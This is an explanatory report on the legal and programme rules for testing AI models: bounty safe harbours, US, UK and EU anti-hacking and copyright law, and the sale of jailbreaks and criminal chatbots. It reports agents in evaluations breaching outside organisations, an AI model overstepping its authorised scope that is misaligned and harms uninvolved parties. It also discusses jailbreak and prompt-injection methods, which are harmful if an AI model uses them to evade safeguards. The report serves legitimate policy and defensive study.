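HackerOne advises companies against deciding alone whether research was in good faith. It wants the company and the researcher to agree and, if they can't, to look to common practice in security research. It also opposes withdrawing protection retroactively. Its advice against deciding alone conflicts directly with the wording of Anthropic's programme, which HackerOne hosts. HackerOne can recommend a standard, but each customer is responsible for its own rules.

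Companies also have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one, for conventional security research, by default in every new programme. Opting in does not change which systems are in scope for testing, so a researcher has to check both the safe harbour and the scope before starting.

The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a retailer adopts it for a shopping assistant built on another company's model, the retailer cannot protect testers from that company, which may see their prompts arriving through the retailer's account. A company's promise also does not bind public prosecutors.

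### Where the permission stops

"Out of scope" can mean that a company will not pay for a finding or that it forbids the test. Anthropic describes most of its exclusions as findings it will not reward, but it forbids testers to attack other people's accounts. A test that is only excluded from rewards may still be permissible, but the tester can't rely on the programme for permission and has to check the ordinary terms of the account.

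**Other people's accounts and data.** Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise any account the tester does not own. It also tells testers to avoid reading other people's communications. Testers who come across such data by accident must report it and may not keep it. Research on attacks against agents needs a victim, but testers can use two accounts of their own, planting the text from one and letting an agent on the other read it. This shows whether the attack works without putting anyone else's data at risk.

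Account rules also help companies to tell a tester's attacks from a criminal's. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme open an account under a HackerOne address and get free access to a version of the company's latest model with the same classifiers, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming. However, this arrangement also lets the company watch everything a tester tries.

Permission to test one kind of harm does not extend to others. A participant in Anthropic's biology programme may seek answers to the biological questions the company supplies. If the same technique seems likely to produce help with fraud, the participant can say so in the report but may not use the free access to try it. Anthropic similarly leaves fraud without malware, cheating in games and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers. It also does not object to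 techniques that reveal the model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, which the company itself publishes.

It makes sense for a company to accept reports on only a few topics, because it has to grade the reports it receives. Checking whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate takes a specialist, and a programme staffed for biology cannot do much with a report about extremist propaganda. Researchers whose subject no programme covers can still email their findings, but without pay and often without any promise of protection.

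Anthropic lets testers in its software programme exploit a vulnerability only as far as necessary to prove that it exists. Someone who finds that a web address exposes customer records should stop at or before the first record. This limit is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because testers must use one repeatedly to prove that it is universal. OpenAI's 2025 campaign required participants to obtain ten answers that the safeguards were supposed to prevent, one for each of its questions. An eleventh question on a subject of the tester's choosing would have added little to the proof and might have produced a more dangerous answer.

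OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. Ten attempts are too few to establish this, because an attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times out of ten. A careful tester will want dozens of runs, and can do them safely if the planted instruction has a harmless goal, such as sending a made-up password to the tester's own server.

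**Using or passing on the output.** Anthropic's software rules forbid testers to download or keep data they collect. Its jailbreak rules mainly restrict what testers may disclose. Participants in the biology programme may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need express permission to disclose jailbreaks, the test questions or details of the classifiers. Some of this secrecy protects the public, since the questions could themselves guide an attacker. Anthropic may store, use and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

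In its policies for software flaws, Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies, and in its disclosure policy it encourages them to do so. Among its jailbreak programmes, only the one for cyber gives researchers the same freedom. The published summary of the biology programme's confidentiality rules includes no such exception.

A tester may not use a finding as leverage either. Anthropic refuses safe harbour to anyone who demands payment as a condition of disclosing a vulnerability or threatens to release it irresponsibly. Accepting an advertised reward is different, because the company set the price and invited the work.

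**Third-party systems.** AI products connect to services that belong to other people. OpenAI invites tests of the risks of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a model use outside tools and data, but requires testers to comply with the terms of any third party involved. Anthropic excludes systems that its contractors and service providers own or control, even those under an Anthropic web address. A tester therefore cannot infer permission from a logo or domain name, and may have to ask who runs the server.

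### Evaluations that reached outside organisations

Companies have broken this last limit in their own tests. Developers assess their models' hacking skills by having agents attack targets prepared for the purpose, and they can authorise any attack on those targets. In 2026, agents at two leading companies went on to attack organisations that had not agreed to be attacked.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused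 its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

During a test run by OpenAI, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

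A human tester can read a list of permitted targets and stop when a server turns out to belong to someone else. A developer that runs hundreds of agents at once cannot rely on each of them to do the same, so it has to make it technically impossible for them to reach anything outside the test. The written authorisation may have been clear in both of these cases, but it did not protect Hugging Face or the three organisations once the isolation failed. The developers' bounty rules did not help either, because they govern what outsiders may do to the developer.

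A cautious evaluation would need named targets, a separate check that the agents can reach the internet only where the test requires it, and someone monitoring the run who can stop it. It would also need a plan for quickly notifying any affected organisation. Conventional penetration tests start with similar precautions, but there is more reason to take them with agents, which act faster than a supervisor can follow.

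### How far companies have met researchers' demands

A year after the safe harbour proposal, 34 authors led by Longpre proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argued that the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lagged far behind reporting in software security. Under their proposal, researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of engagement. AI companies would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws, with legal protection for participants. New infrastructure would send each report to all affected parties.

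The proposal was meant to fix a problem that a safe harbour does not solve, which is that a researcher who is certain not to be sued may still have nowhere to send a finding. A standard form also helps the recipient, who has to reproduce the flaw before repairing it. But a form cannot make a company care about a kind of harm it has decided not to handle, so the proposal also recommended broad programmes.

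Legal protection has advanced further than account protection, at least on paper. Researchers can now point to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, a ready-made text that any HackerOne customer can adopt. HackerOne names the 2025 paper and the memo by Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations the text follows. This still falls far short of the universal commitment the open letter sought. For account protection, accepted participants in Anthropic's biology programme get access intended for attacks, and adopters of HackerOne's framework offer limited exemptions from their terms, but an independent researcher on an ordinary account usually has neither.

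Companies now accept a wider range of reports. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts safety problems that a conventional security programme would reject, and Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone. Both programmes are still narrower than the 34 authors wanted, because OpenAI excludes most jailbreaks and Anthropic's open programme covers only one model and one domain. Researchers can now use the FLARE-AI tool for shared reporting, but companies are not required to take part.

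Who chooses the testers for the most dangerous subjects has hardly changed. Longpre objected in his talk that researchers had explicit permission only through selective access programmes run by the companies, which left many groups unrepresented. The biology programmes still work this way. Selecting testers is defensible here because the work involves answers that could help someone build a weapon. But an independent body could choose the testers instead of the company and still keep dangerous people out.

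### Evaluators whom companies invite

Some organisations test models under individual agreements with developers, often before release. These agreements authorise their attacks and can give them much deeper access than bounty hunters get. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that companies usually opt in to such testing or pay for it, so they control the terms. Developers have reportedly limited what evaluators could learn about their models and demanded results very quickly.

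After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would work more with outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in late September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to use an independent external auditor or evaluator. These commitments have made it more urgent to define "independent".

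The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The standard gives evaluators a common set of conditions to insist on when they negotiate with a developer, but it does not itself authorise any testing. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, makes similar demands for evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose how much access they had. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.

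Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company under test owns them, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He adds that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who used to work at the company under test, has given his shares in it to his sister, and receives a lucrative job offer from her during the assessment.

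Several of these gaps look easy to close. For example, the Forum could add a waiting period after employment at a developer and require evaluators to report job offers. Close ties are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show that an evaluator has softened a finding. A strict rule might also exclude many of the few people with the right skills, because they learned those skills at AI companies.

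Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome report may not be invited back, and no clause in the current agreement can prevent that. Banning payments that depend on the findings does not solve the problem either, because the company can choose another evaluator next time. Editorial control lets an evaluator publish criticism, but one that relies on developers for access still has to consider whether publishing it will jeopardise that access.

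## Anti-hacking and copyright law on testing without permission

A developer whose terms forbid jailbreaking can close a researcher's account without going to court. It can also sue, but it has to prove a breach of contract or of a statute, and usually some loss. A prosecutor has to prove a crime, regardless of the developer's terms. A rule that protects a researcher from one of these consequences may not protect them from the others, but warnings about "legal risk" tend not to distinguish between them.

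### Authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest provision makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding "authorized access". The Act carries both criminal and civil penalties, according to the law firm Kaufman & Canoles in *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*, so a company can sue over conduct that a prosecutor could also charge.

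Courts disagreed for years about whether someone who was allowed to use a computer broke the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from an area of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a file, folder or database.

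This reasoning favours a researcher with a chatbot account. A paying customer may send prompts and read the answers, and a jailbreak changes the answers without opening a new part of the company's computers. A developer could argue that its classifiers are gates too, but that argument is weak for an answer that did not exist until the model wrote it, and much stronger for stored material. If a jailbroken agent opens another customer's files, the researcher has reached an area that was off limits in the sense the Court described. In a footnote, the Court left open whether contracts and policies can close a gate or only technical barriers can, so a developer may still argue that its terms of service closed one.

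A researcher's legal position weakens once the developer has expressly withdrawn permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but that a company did violate it by continuing to use Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opens a second account after the developer has closed the first and told them in writing to stay away is closer to that company's position than to Van Buren's.

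The same court ruled on AI agents on 4 August 2026, as *Policy Pulse* reported. Amazon had won an injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can act for its users on Amazon's site. The judges lifted the injunction because the user accessed the site and the agent was only a tool. By the same logic, researchers who run jailbreaks through an automated script are the ones accessing the model and remain responsible for having permission. The judges left Amazon free to pursue contract and tort claims, and a developer would also find it easier to bring a contract claim against a jailbreaker than a CFAA claim.

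### What the Justice Department's policy covers

The U.S. Department of Justice has directed federal prosecutors since May 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. Researchers must design the work to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve the safety of the class of devices, machines or online services to which the computer belongs, or of the people who use them. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant intended to do such research and did so.

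A chatbot is an online service, but a jailbreak may not always expose a "security flaw". A bypass that obtains help with a weapon fits the definition fairly well, because closing it makes the service safer for the public. A test of whether the model gives racist advice to landlords is harder to call security research, even if the result is useful.

Another part of the policy probably helps jailbreakers more. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the Department will not prosecute most cases in which someone merely exceeded what a contract allowed. The Department's examples of conduct that does not warrant charges include embellishing an online dating profile against the site's rules. Someone who has only broken a chatbot's terms of service can rely on this part of the policy without showing that the work was security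 research.

The policy governs only prosecutors. Legal experts quoted in Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) warned that defendants cannot use it as a defence in court and that it does not stop civil suits. The Department can change it without asking Congress. The Department has since moved the 2022 announcement to an archive of pages that may be outdated, though *Policy Pulse* wrote in August 2026 that researchers still relied on the same prosecutorial discretion. That month President Trump authorised vetted private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. His memorandum did not amend the CFAA or protect good-faith research.

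### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Breaking the encryption is enough for liability, even if nobody copies the film. AI models run on copyrighted software, so researchers worried that a company might claim that its safeguards are such a measure and that a jailbreak circumvents them. The copyright owner can sue over circumvention, but it is a crime only if done wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and academics would seldom meet that test.

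Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register recommends an exemption only if a preponderance of the evidence shows that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of copyrighted works (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024 final rule). An exemption for good-faith security research already existed when the 2024 round began.

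Supporters of a new exemption for AI research thought the existing one was too narrow. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records a meeting that August in which they asked the Office to cover good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI, whether or not it concerned security or safety. Klyman and Longpre, who had proposed the safe harbour for AI research, represented the academics. The exemption would have covered studies of output that was biased, sexually explicit or in breach of copyright, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult on exemptions, supported the researchers.

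The U.S. Copyright Office lists among the proposal's opponents an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Those licensors have an obvious interest in keeping exemptions to section 1201 narrow. But the proposal failed because the Register, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the researchers' difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms", an argument that does not depend on protecting films. An exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from using its control over its own service to close a tester's account.

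Perlmutter also reasoned that, although trustworthy AI was important, Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. The Office called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" (quoted in Ritti, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*, 2024). It also found too little evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred researchers, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, adopting the Register's recommendation in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

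The refusal may have helped jailbreak researchers more than it harmed them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the Office accepted that jailbreak prompts, prompt injection and opening a new account after losing one over research do not by themselves violate section 1201. The Center sympathised with the losing side and had reason to find good news in the result. But IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that a Copyright Office official also said the research fell outside section 1201, which fits Perlmutter's main reason for refusing.

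A court could still disagree with the Office. The Office's view also does not help someone who breaks encryption to extract a model's code or parameters, since that is ordinary circumvention. A researcher who opens a new account without violating section 1201 may still face a CFAA claim if the developer has told them to stay away.

In the next round, four petitioners had asked by September 2026 to renew the security research exemption, according to *Policy Pulse*. On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that it has grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and will take comments until March 2027. The deadline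 for proposing further exemptions passed on 24 August.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act treats access as unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". NCC Group, a security company that campaigns for reform, emphasises that a good motive makes no difference.

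In a 1999 extradition case, the House of Lords applied those words to an American Express employee who was assigned certain customers' accounts but was able to open others, and did. It held that she had no authority to open them. British courts may therefore give more weight than American ones to limits that an owner has stated but not enforced technically. A developer could argue that it consented to ordinary conversation with its chatbot but not to prompts its usage policy forbids. The researcher could answer that they had permission to access everything they reached, and that the policy limits only how customers may use the service.

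Researchers have campaigned for a statutory defence for good-faith work. In a February 2026 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the government was still reviewing the Act. The next day an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for a defence within a year, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

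The government went further in May, when it promised in the King's Speech to reform the Act through a National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this "a genuine turning point". But Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the safe harbour researchers had hoped for.

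In early September a cross-party group of peers was still trying to amend a different bill to require a review of whether a defence was needed. *Policy Pulse* reported that the Lords had not yet considered the amendment, so British researchers still had no statutory defence. The amendment refers to security researchers, vulnerability testers and people who study threats. A defence drafted in those terms might not cover someone testing a chatbot for bias.

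### The European Union

EU countries write their own hacking offences, but a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets a minimum. They must punish intentional access "without right" gained by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The directive's preamble says that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. This would help most jailbreakers, though a prosecutor might argue that a safety classifier is a security measure.

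The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, to carry out adversarial testing, but it does not give outsiders a right to test those models. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help developers comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access, and promise not to retaliate against them legally or technically for their tests or findings.

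The promise covers only evaluators who do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The promise comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted than anything in American or British law, because it covers technical retaliation, which would include closing an account. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The promise also appears in a passage about evaluators the developer has given access to, so an academic who tests uninvited from an ordinary account probably can't rely on it.

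Individual countries can go further. Latvia opened a consultation in July 2026 on a law that would let researchers probe the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure. *Policy Pulse* criticised the draft because researchers' protection would depend partly on whether the system was harmed, however careful they had been. The draft's explanatory notes also forbid using a vulnerability to verify its impact. This would be a problem for jailbreak research, because researchers usually show that a jailbreak works by using it and examining the answer.

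### Which consequences have actually happened

The documented cases mostly involve lost accounts, and Longpre has said that researchers have lost theirs with many companies. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film illustrator, after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from films, and banned him again when he opened a new account. Southen described this in an article with Gary Marcus in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. His testing was in good faith, but it was not really jailbreaking because his prompts were mostly plain requests.

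After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI claimed in a February 2024 court filing that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. OpenAI made this claim in its defence and did not sue over the prompts, but the filing shows how a developer might describe a jailbreak to a judge.

Security researchers in general can face criminal investigation. In June 2026, Latvian police opened proceedings against an expert who had publicly analysed a data breach at the state forestry company. None of these examples is a civil suit or a prosecution against a good-faith jailbreak researcher, though some disputes may never have become public.

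Fear of legal action can still discourage research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that people's reluctance to test AI systems creates risk for everyone. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the subject. In 2024, the Copyright Office was not persuaded that section 1201 caused much of that reluctance. Researchers may be reacting mainly to the terms of service, which a contractual safe harbour can relax.

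### An ordinary case

Suppose an American academic pays for access to a chatbot and sends it 200 harmful requests worded to bypass its safeguards. The terms of service forbid this. She stores the answers securely and publishes only the percentage of requests that succeeded.

She could easily lose the account. The developer can close it without proving anything in court, and its monitoring may flag her prompts long before the paper appears.

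A civil claim is possible but unattractive. The developer could probably show a breach of contract but would struggle to show much loss, because the researcher paid for her use and published no prompts. A CFAA suit would usually require at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and the Court in *Van Buren* linked loss under the Act to technological harms such as corrupted files, which do not include embarrassment over a high success rate. The Copyright Office's view would also make a claim under section 1201 difficult.

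Prosecution is the least likely outcome. Her account gave her access to the model, she opened nobody else's data, and the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking terms of service. By publishing only a percentage, she also avoids offences that involve supplying tools to others. The risk would be much greater if she asked the model for sexual images of children.

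In Britain, the developer would have a better argument that the researcher lacked authorisation, and she would have no statutory defence. Prosecutors must still consider whether a case is in the public interest, which would help her if she had reported her results to the developer and caused no damage.

She could ask the developer for permission first. Written permission would remove most of the risk. But if the developer refuses and she tests anyway, the refusal becomes evidence that she knew she lacked permission, leaving her worse off than if she had never asked.

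## Selling and distributing bypasses

Someone who sells a working jailbreak or posts it online gives other people an attack they can use, unlike an academic who tests a chatbot and publishes only percentages. Both the law and the security profession judge the sale or publication separately from the testing behind it.

### Why it matters who pays

OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. If a researcher sold the same prompt to the public for the same amount, most security professionals would condemn the sale. They would object to who bought the prompt and what happened next, not to the payment.

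A developer that buys a jailbreak can already get harmful answers from its own model, so the sale creates no new attacker. The developer can also repair the safeguard, and the researcher keeps the reward if it does. Someone who sells a jailbreak to users has a product that stops working when the developer fixes the weakness, so they have to hide the weakness from the developer. If they charge a subscription, they earn money for every month the weakness stays open.

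A secret sale gives the attack to fewer people than a public post, but it can do more harm if the weakness stays unrepaired for longer. In the invented example of a bypass that five people know, publication led to 4,100 attacker-days before the fix. If the researcher instead sells it to 50 customers, the 55 people who have it reach that total in about 75 days and reach 20,075 in a year. The sale therefore does less harm than publication only if the developer repairs the weakness within 75 days, and the seller will try to prevent that repair. This comparison also understates the relative harm of selling, because many readers of a public post never try the attack, whereas people who pay for one usually mean to use it.

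### Brokers, toolkits and unrestricted chatbots

A broker who buys jailbreaks may pass them to the developer or to someone who wants to use them. Both kinds of intermediary exist for ordinary software. HackerOne passes reports to the organisation that can fix the flaw. Zerodium, an exploit broker, advertised up to $2.5 million in 2019 for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. It said its customers were governments. Contracts in that trade have sometimes spread the price over several months and stopped the payments if the vendor patched the flaw, which gives the finder a financial reason to keep the flaw secret.

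A government may want a jailbreak for lawful work, but while it keeps the weakness secret, anyone else who finds the weakness can exploit it too. A researcher can ask a broker who the final customer is and whether the contract allows the researcher to report the weakness to the developer. A broker who won't answer probably intends the weakness to stay unfixed.

A red-teaming firm that sells an attack toolkit has a better case, because its customers are mostly businesses testing products they want to fix. But the toolkit works just as well on other people's products. Criminals used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating break-ins, so widely that its owner and Microsoft obtained a court order against them in 2023. A firm can check its customers, restrict the tool to systems they have shown they control, and report each new attack to the affected model developers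 before adding it. Reporting changes the firm's incentives the most, because the firm then has to earn its fees by finding new attacks instead of profiting from private ones that still work.

The ethics of the third case, a subscription to a chatbot advertised as unrestricted, depend on the model behind it. If the seller has put a jailbreak in front of another company's commercial model, the service is open to every objection to selling the prompt. If the service runs an open-weight model under a licence that allows changes, the seller is not hiding a weakness from anyone who could fix it, so the objection is to the help that customers get.

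10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a company of this second kind. Venice.ai commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests. It sells access to uncensored models from $0.20 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), alongside mainstream models. The researchers found 77 public code repositories that used Venice's service or the commissioned model, including coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot once marketed to criminals. A novelist and a fraudster may therefore be using the same product, and its price and refusal rate don't show how many customers resemble either.

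### What underground sellers delivered

Criminal markets have sold chatbots since 2023, some of them fake. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and identified 14 commercial services for writing malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites that host custom chatbots.

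Prices ranged from a single payment of $10 for Evil-GPT to $199 a month for BLACKHATGPT. XXXGPT cost $90 a month and was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak prompt. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT were good at producing malicious code that compiled and evaded malware scanners. But the researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access to any of them.

Two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Some buyers complained on forums that WormGPT had sent them nothing, so the revenue reflects what people would pay for the tool as advertised. It cannot show how many received a working tool, let alone how many used it to commit a crime.

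These purchases gave money to people the researchers believed were criminals. Their university's ethics board approved the plan, and the researchers asked each seller for a free sample first and did not try to identify anyone. They still had to buy seven of the nine services they obtained. The payments seem justified, since only a paying customer could have discovered that some sellers delivered nothing. A study that bought on a larger scale would need a stronger reason.

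Services built on a company's hosted model also depended on the company keeping that model available. Three of them stopped working when OpenAI withdrew two older models in January 2024, and by March only four of the nine that the researchers had obtained were still running. A developer can sometimes shut down a seller's service without identifying the seller.

All of this data is from the trade's first year. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a more recent study of forums, found that discussion of "Dark AI" products had declined since early 2024 and that users now mostly talked about jailbreaking mainstream models. Many reviewers thought the Dark AI products were not very useful, and the study found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them. Criminals who succeed have good reasons not to post about it, so the forums are better evidence of disappointment with these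 products than of the harm they have done.

### Microsoft's action against Storm-2139

The best-documented court case about selling access to bypassed safeguards also involves stolen credentials. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the federal court for eastern Virginia in December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists Michael Nachmanoff as the judge. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users.

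Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, names four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It also makes allegations against an unnamed person in Austria and seven unnamed users.

According to the complaint, the group sold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models, along with instructions for producing harmful images. Customers allegedly made thousands of these images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The group got in with stolen API keys, which are codes that identify a paying customer's software to the service. Microsoft says publicly that the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but in the complaint it says it does not know exactly how the group obtained all of them. The group's software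 sent users' requests through a relay server under the stolen keys and helped users get around the content filters.

Microsoft pleaded seven claims:

- unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act;
- circumvention of technological measures under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act;
- trafficking in circumvention technology under the same section;
- false designation of origin under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, because the images carried Microsoft's mark in their metadata;
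- racketeering, based on wire fraud and fraud with access credentials;
- trespass to its computers;
- interference with its contracts with customers.

For each of the two copyright claims, Microsoft asks for either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations. For 2,500 violations, the second option comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

Most of Microsoft's claims would stand even if nobody had bypassed a content filter. Three of the unnamed users allegedly gained access unlawfully, and Microsoft is pursuing them even though they do not appear to have made anything it prohibits. Someone who sells a jailbreak prompt for use with ordinary paid accounts would face few of these claims.

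The circumvention claim could apply to such a seller. Microsoft argues that its filters are copyrighted software and that evading them opened parts of its system that would otherwise have stayed closed. If a court agreed, it would be treating a safety filter as an access control, contrary to the US Copyright Office's reported view that jailbreak prompts do not by themselves violate section 1201. But the judge could decide the claim on the stolen keys alone, without ruling on whether a safety filter is an access control.

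The known rulings are a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group used. Courts grant such orders before trial, so the orders do not establish that the allegations are true. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications with possible criminal proceedings. In February 2025, it was preparing to refer suspects to police in the United States and abroad.

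Microsoft considers the seizure a powerful deterrent because members of the group began to blame one another and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers with accusations. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. These reactions are evidence that the lawsuit disrupted one group, but they give little indication of whether other sellers took notice. Microsoft kept the prompts and images out of its court filings to avoid spreading them further.

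In a later civil case, a federal judge in New York issued an order on 26 June barring an alleged Chinese cybercrime group from using Google's Gemini and other AI tools for text message scams, according to *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* (Varona, 2026). A court can issue such an order without finding that the group bypassed a safeguard or sold a way to do so.

### Offences of supplying tools

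Laws against supplying hacking tools predate chatbots, and they fit some jailbreaks much better than others.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, covers making, selling or distributing a device "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. A device includes a computer program, but the article does not mention plain text. A court might count a prompt as a device if it takes over somebody else's AI agent and makes it hand over private files, because the prompt functions as a program and the result is illegal access. The article is a poor fit for a prompt that gets weapon instructions from the buyer's own chatbot account, since producing those instructions is not one of the listed crimes.

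The supplier must act intentionally and without right. The treaty excludes tools made for authorised testing, which protects honest red-teaming firms. It separately covers passwords and access codes supplied with the intent that someone will use them for one of the crimes. Countries may opt out of parts of the article, but they must punish the sale of access codes, so selling stolen API keys is a much clearer offence than selling prompts.

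Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an "article" intending that someone will use it to commit or assist a computer misuse offence, or believing that such use is likely. The section defines "article" to include data held in electronic form, so a saved prompt qualifies. Sellers who say they don't care what customers do may still be guilty if they believed such use was likely.

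Prosecutors still need a computer misuse offence that the prompt would assist. As with testing, they could argue that jailbreaking a chatbot against its terms is itself unauthorised access. They would have an easier argument if the seller expected customers to attack someone with ransomware written by the chatbot, because that attack is plainly an offence. The court would only have to accept that a prompt used to write the ransomware assisted the attack. If a chatbot is advertised for writing phishing emails, section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 may be simpler to use. It punishes anyone who supplies an article, again including electronic data, knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it to be used for fraud.

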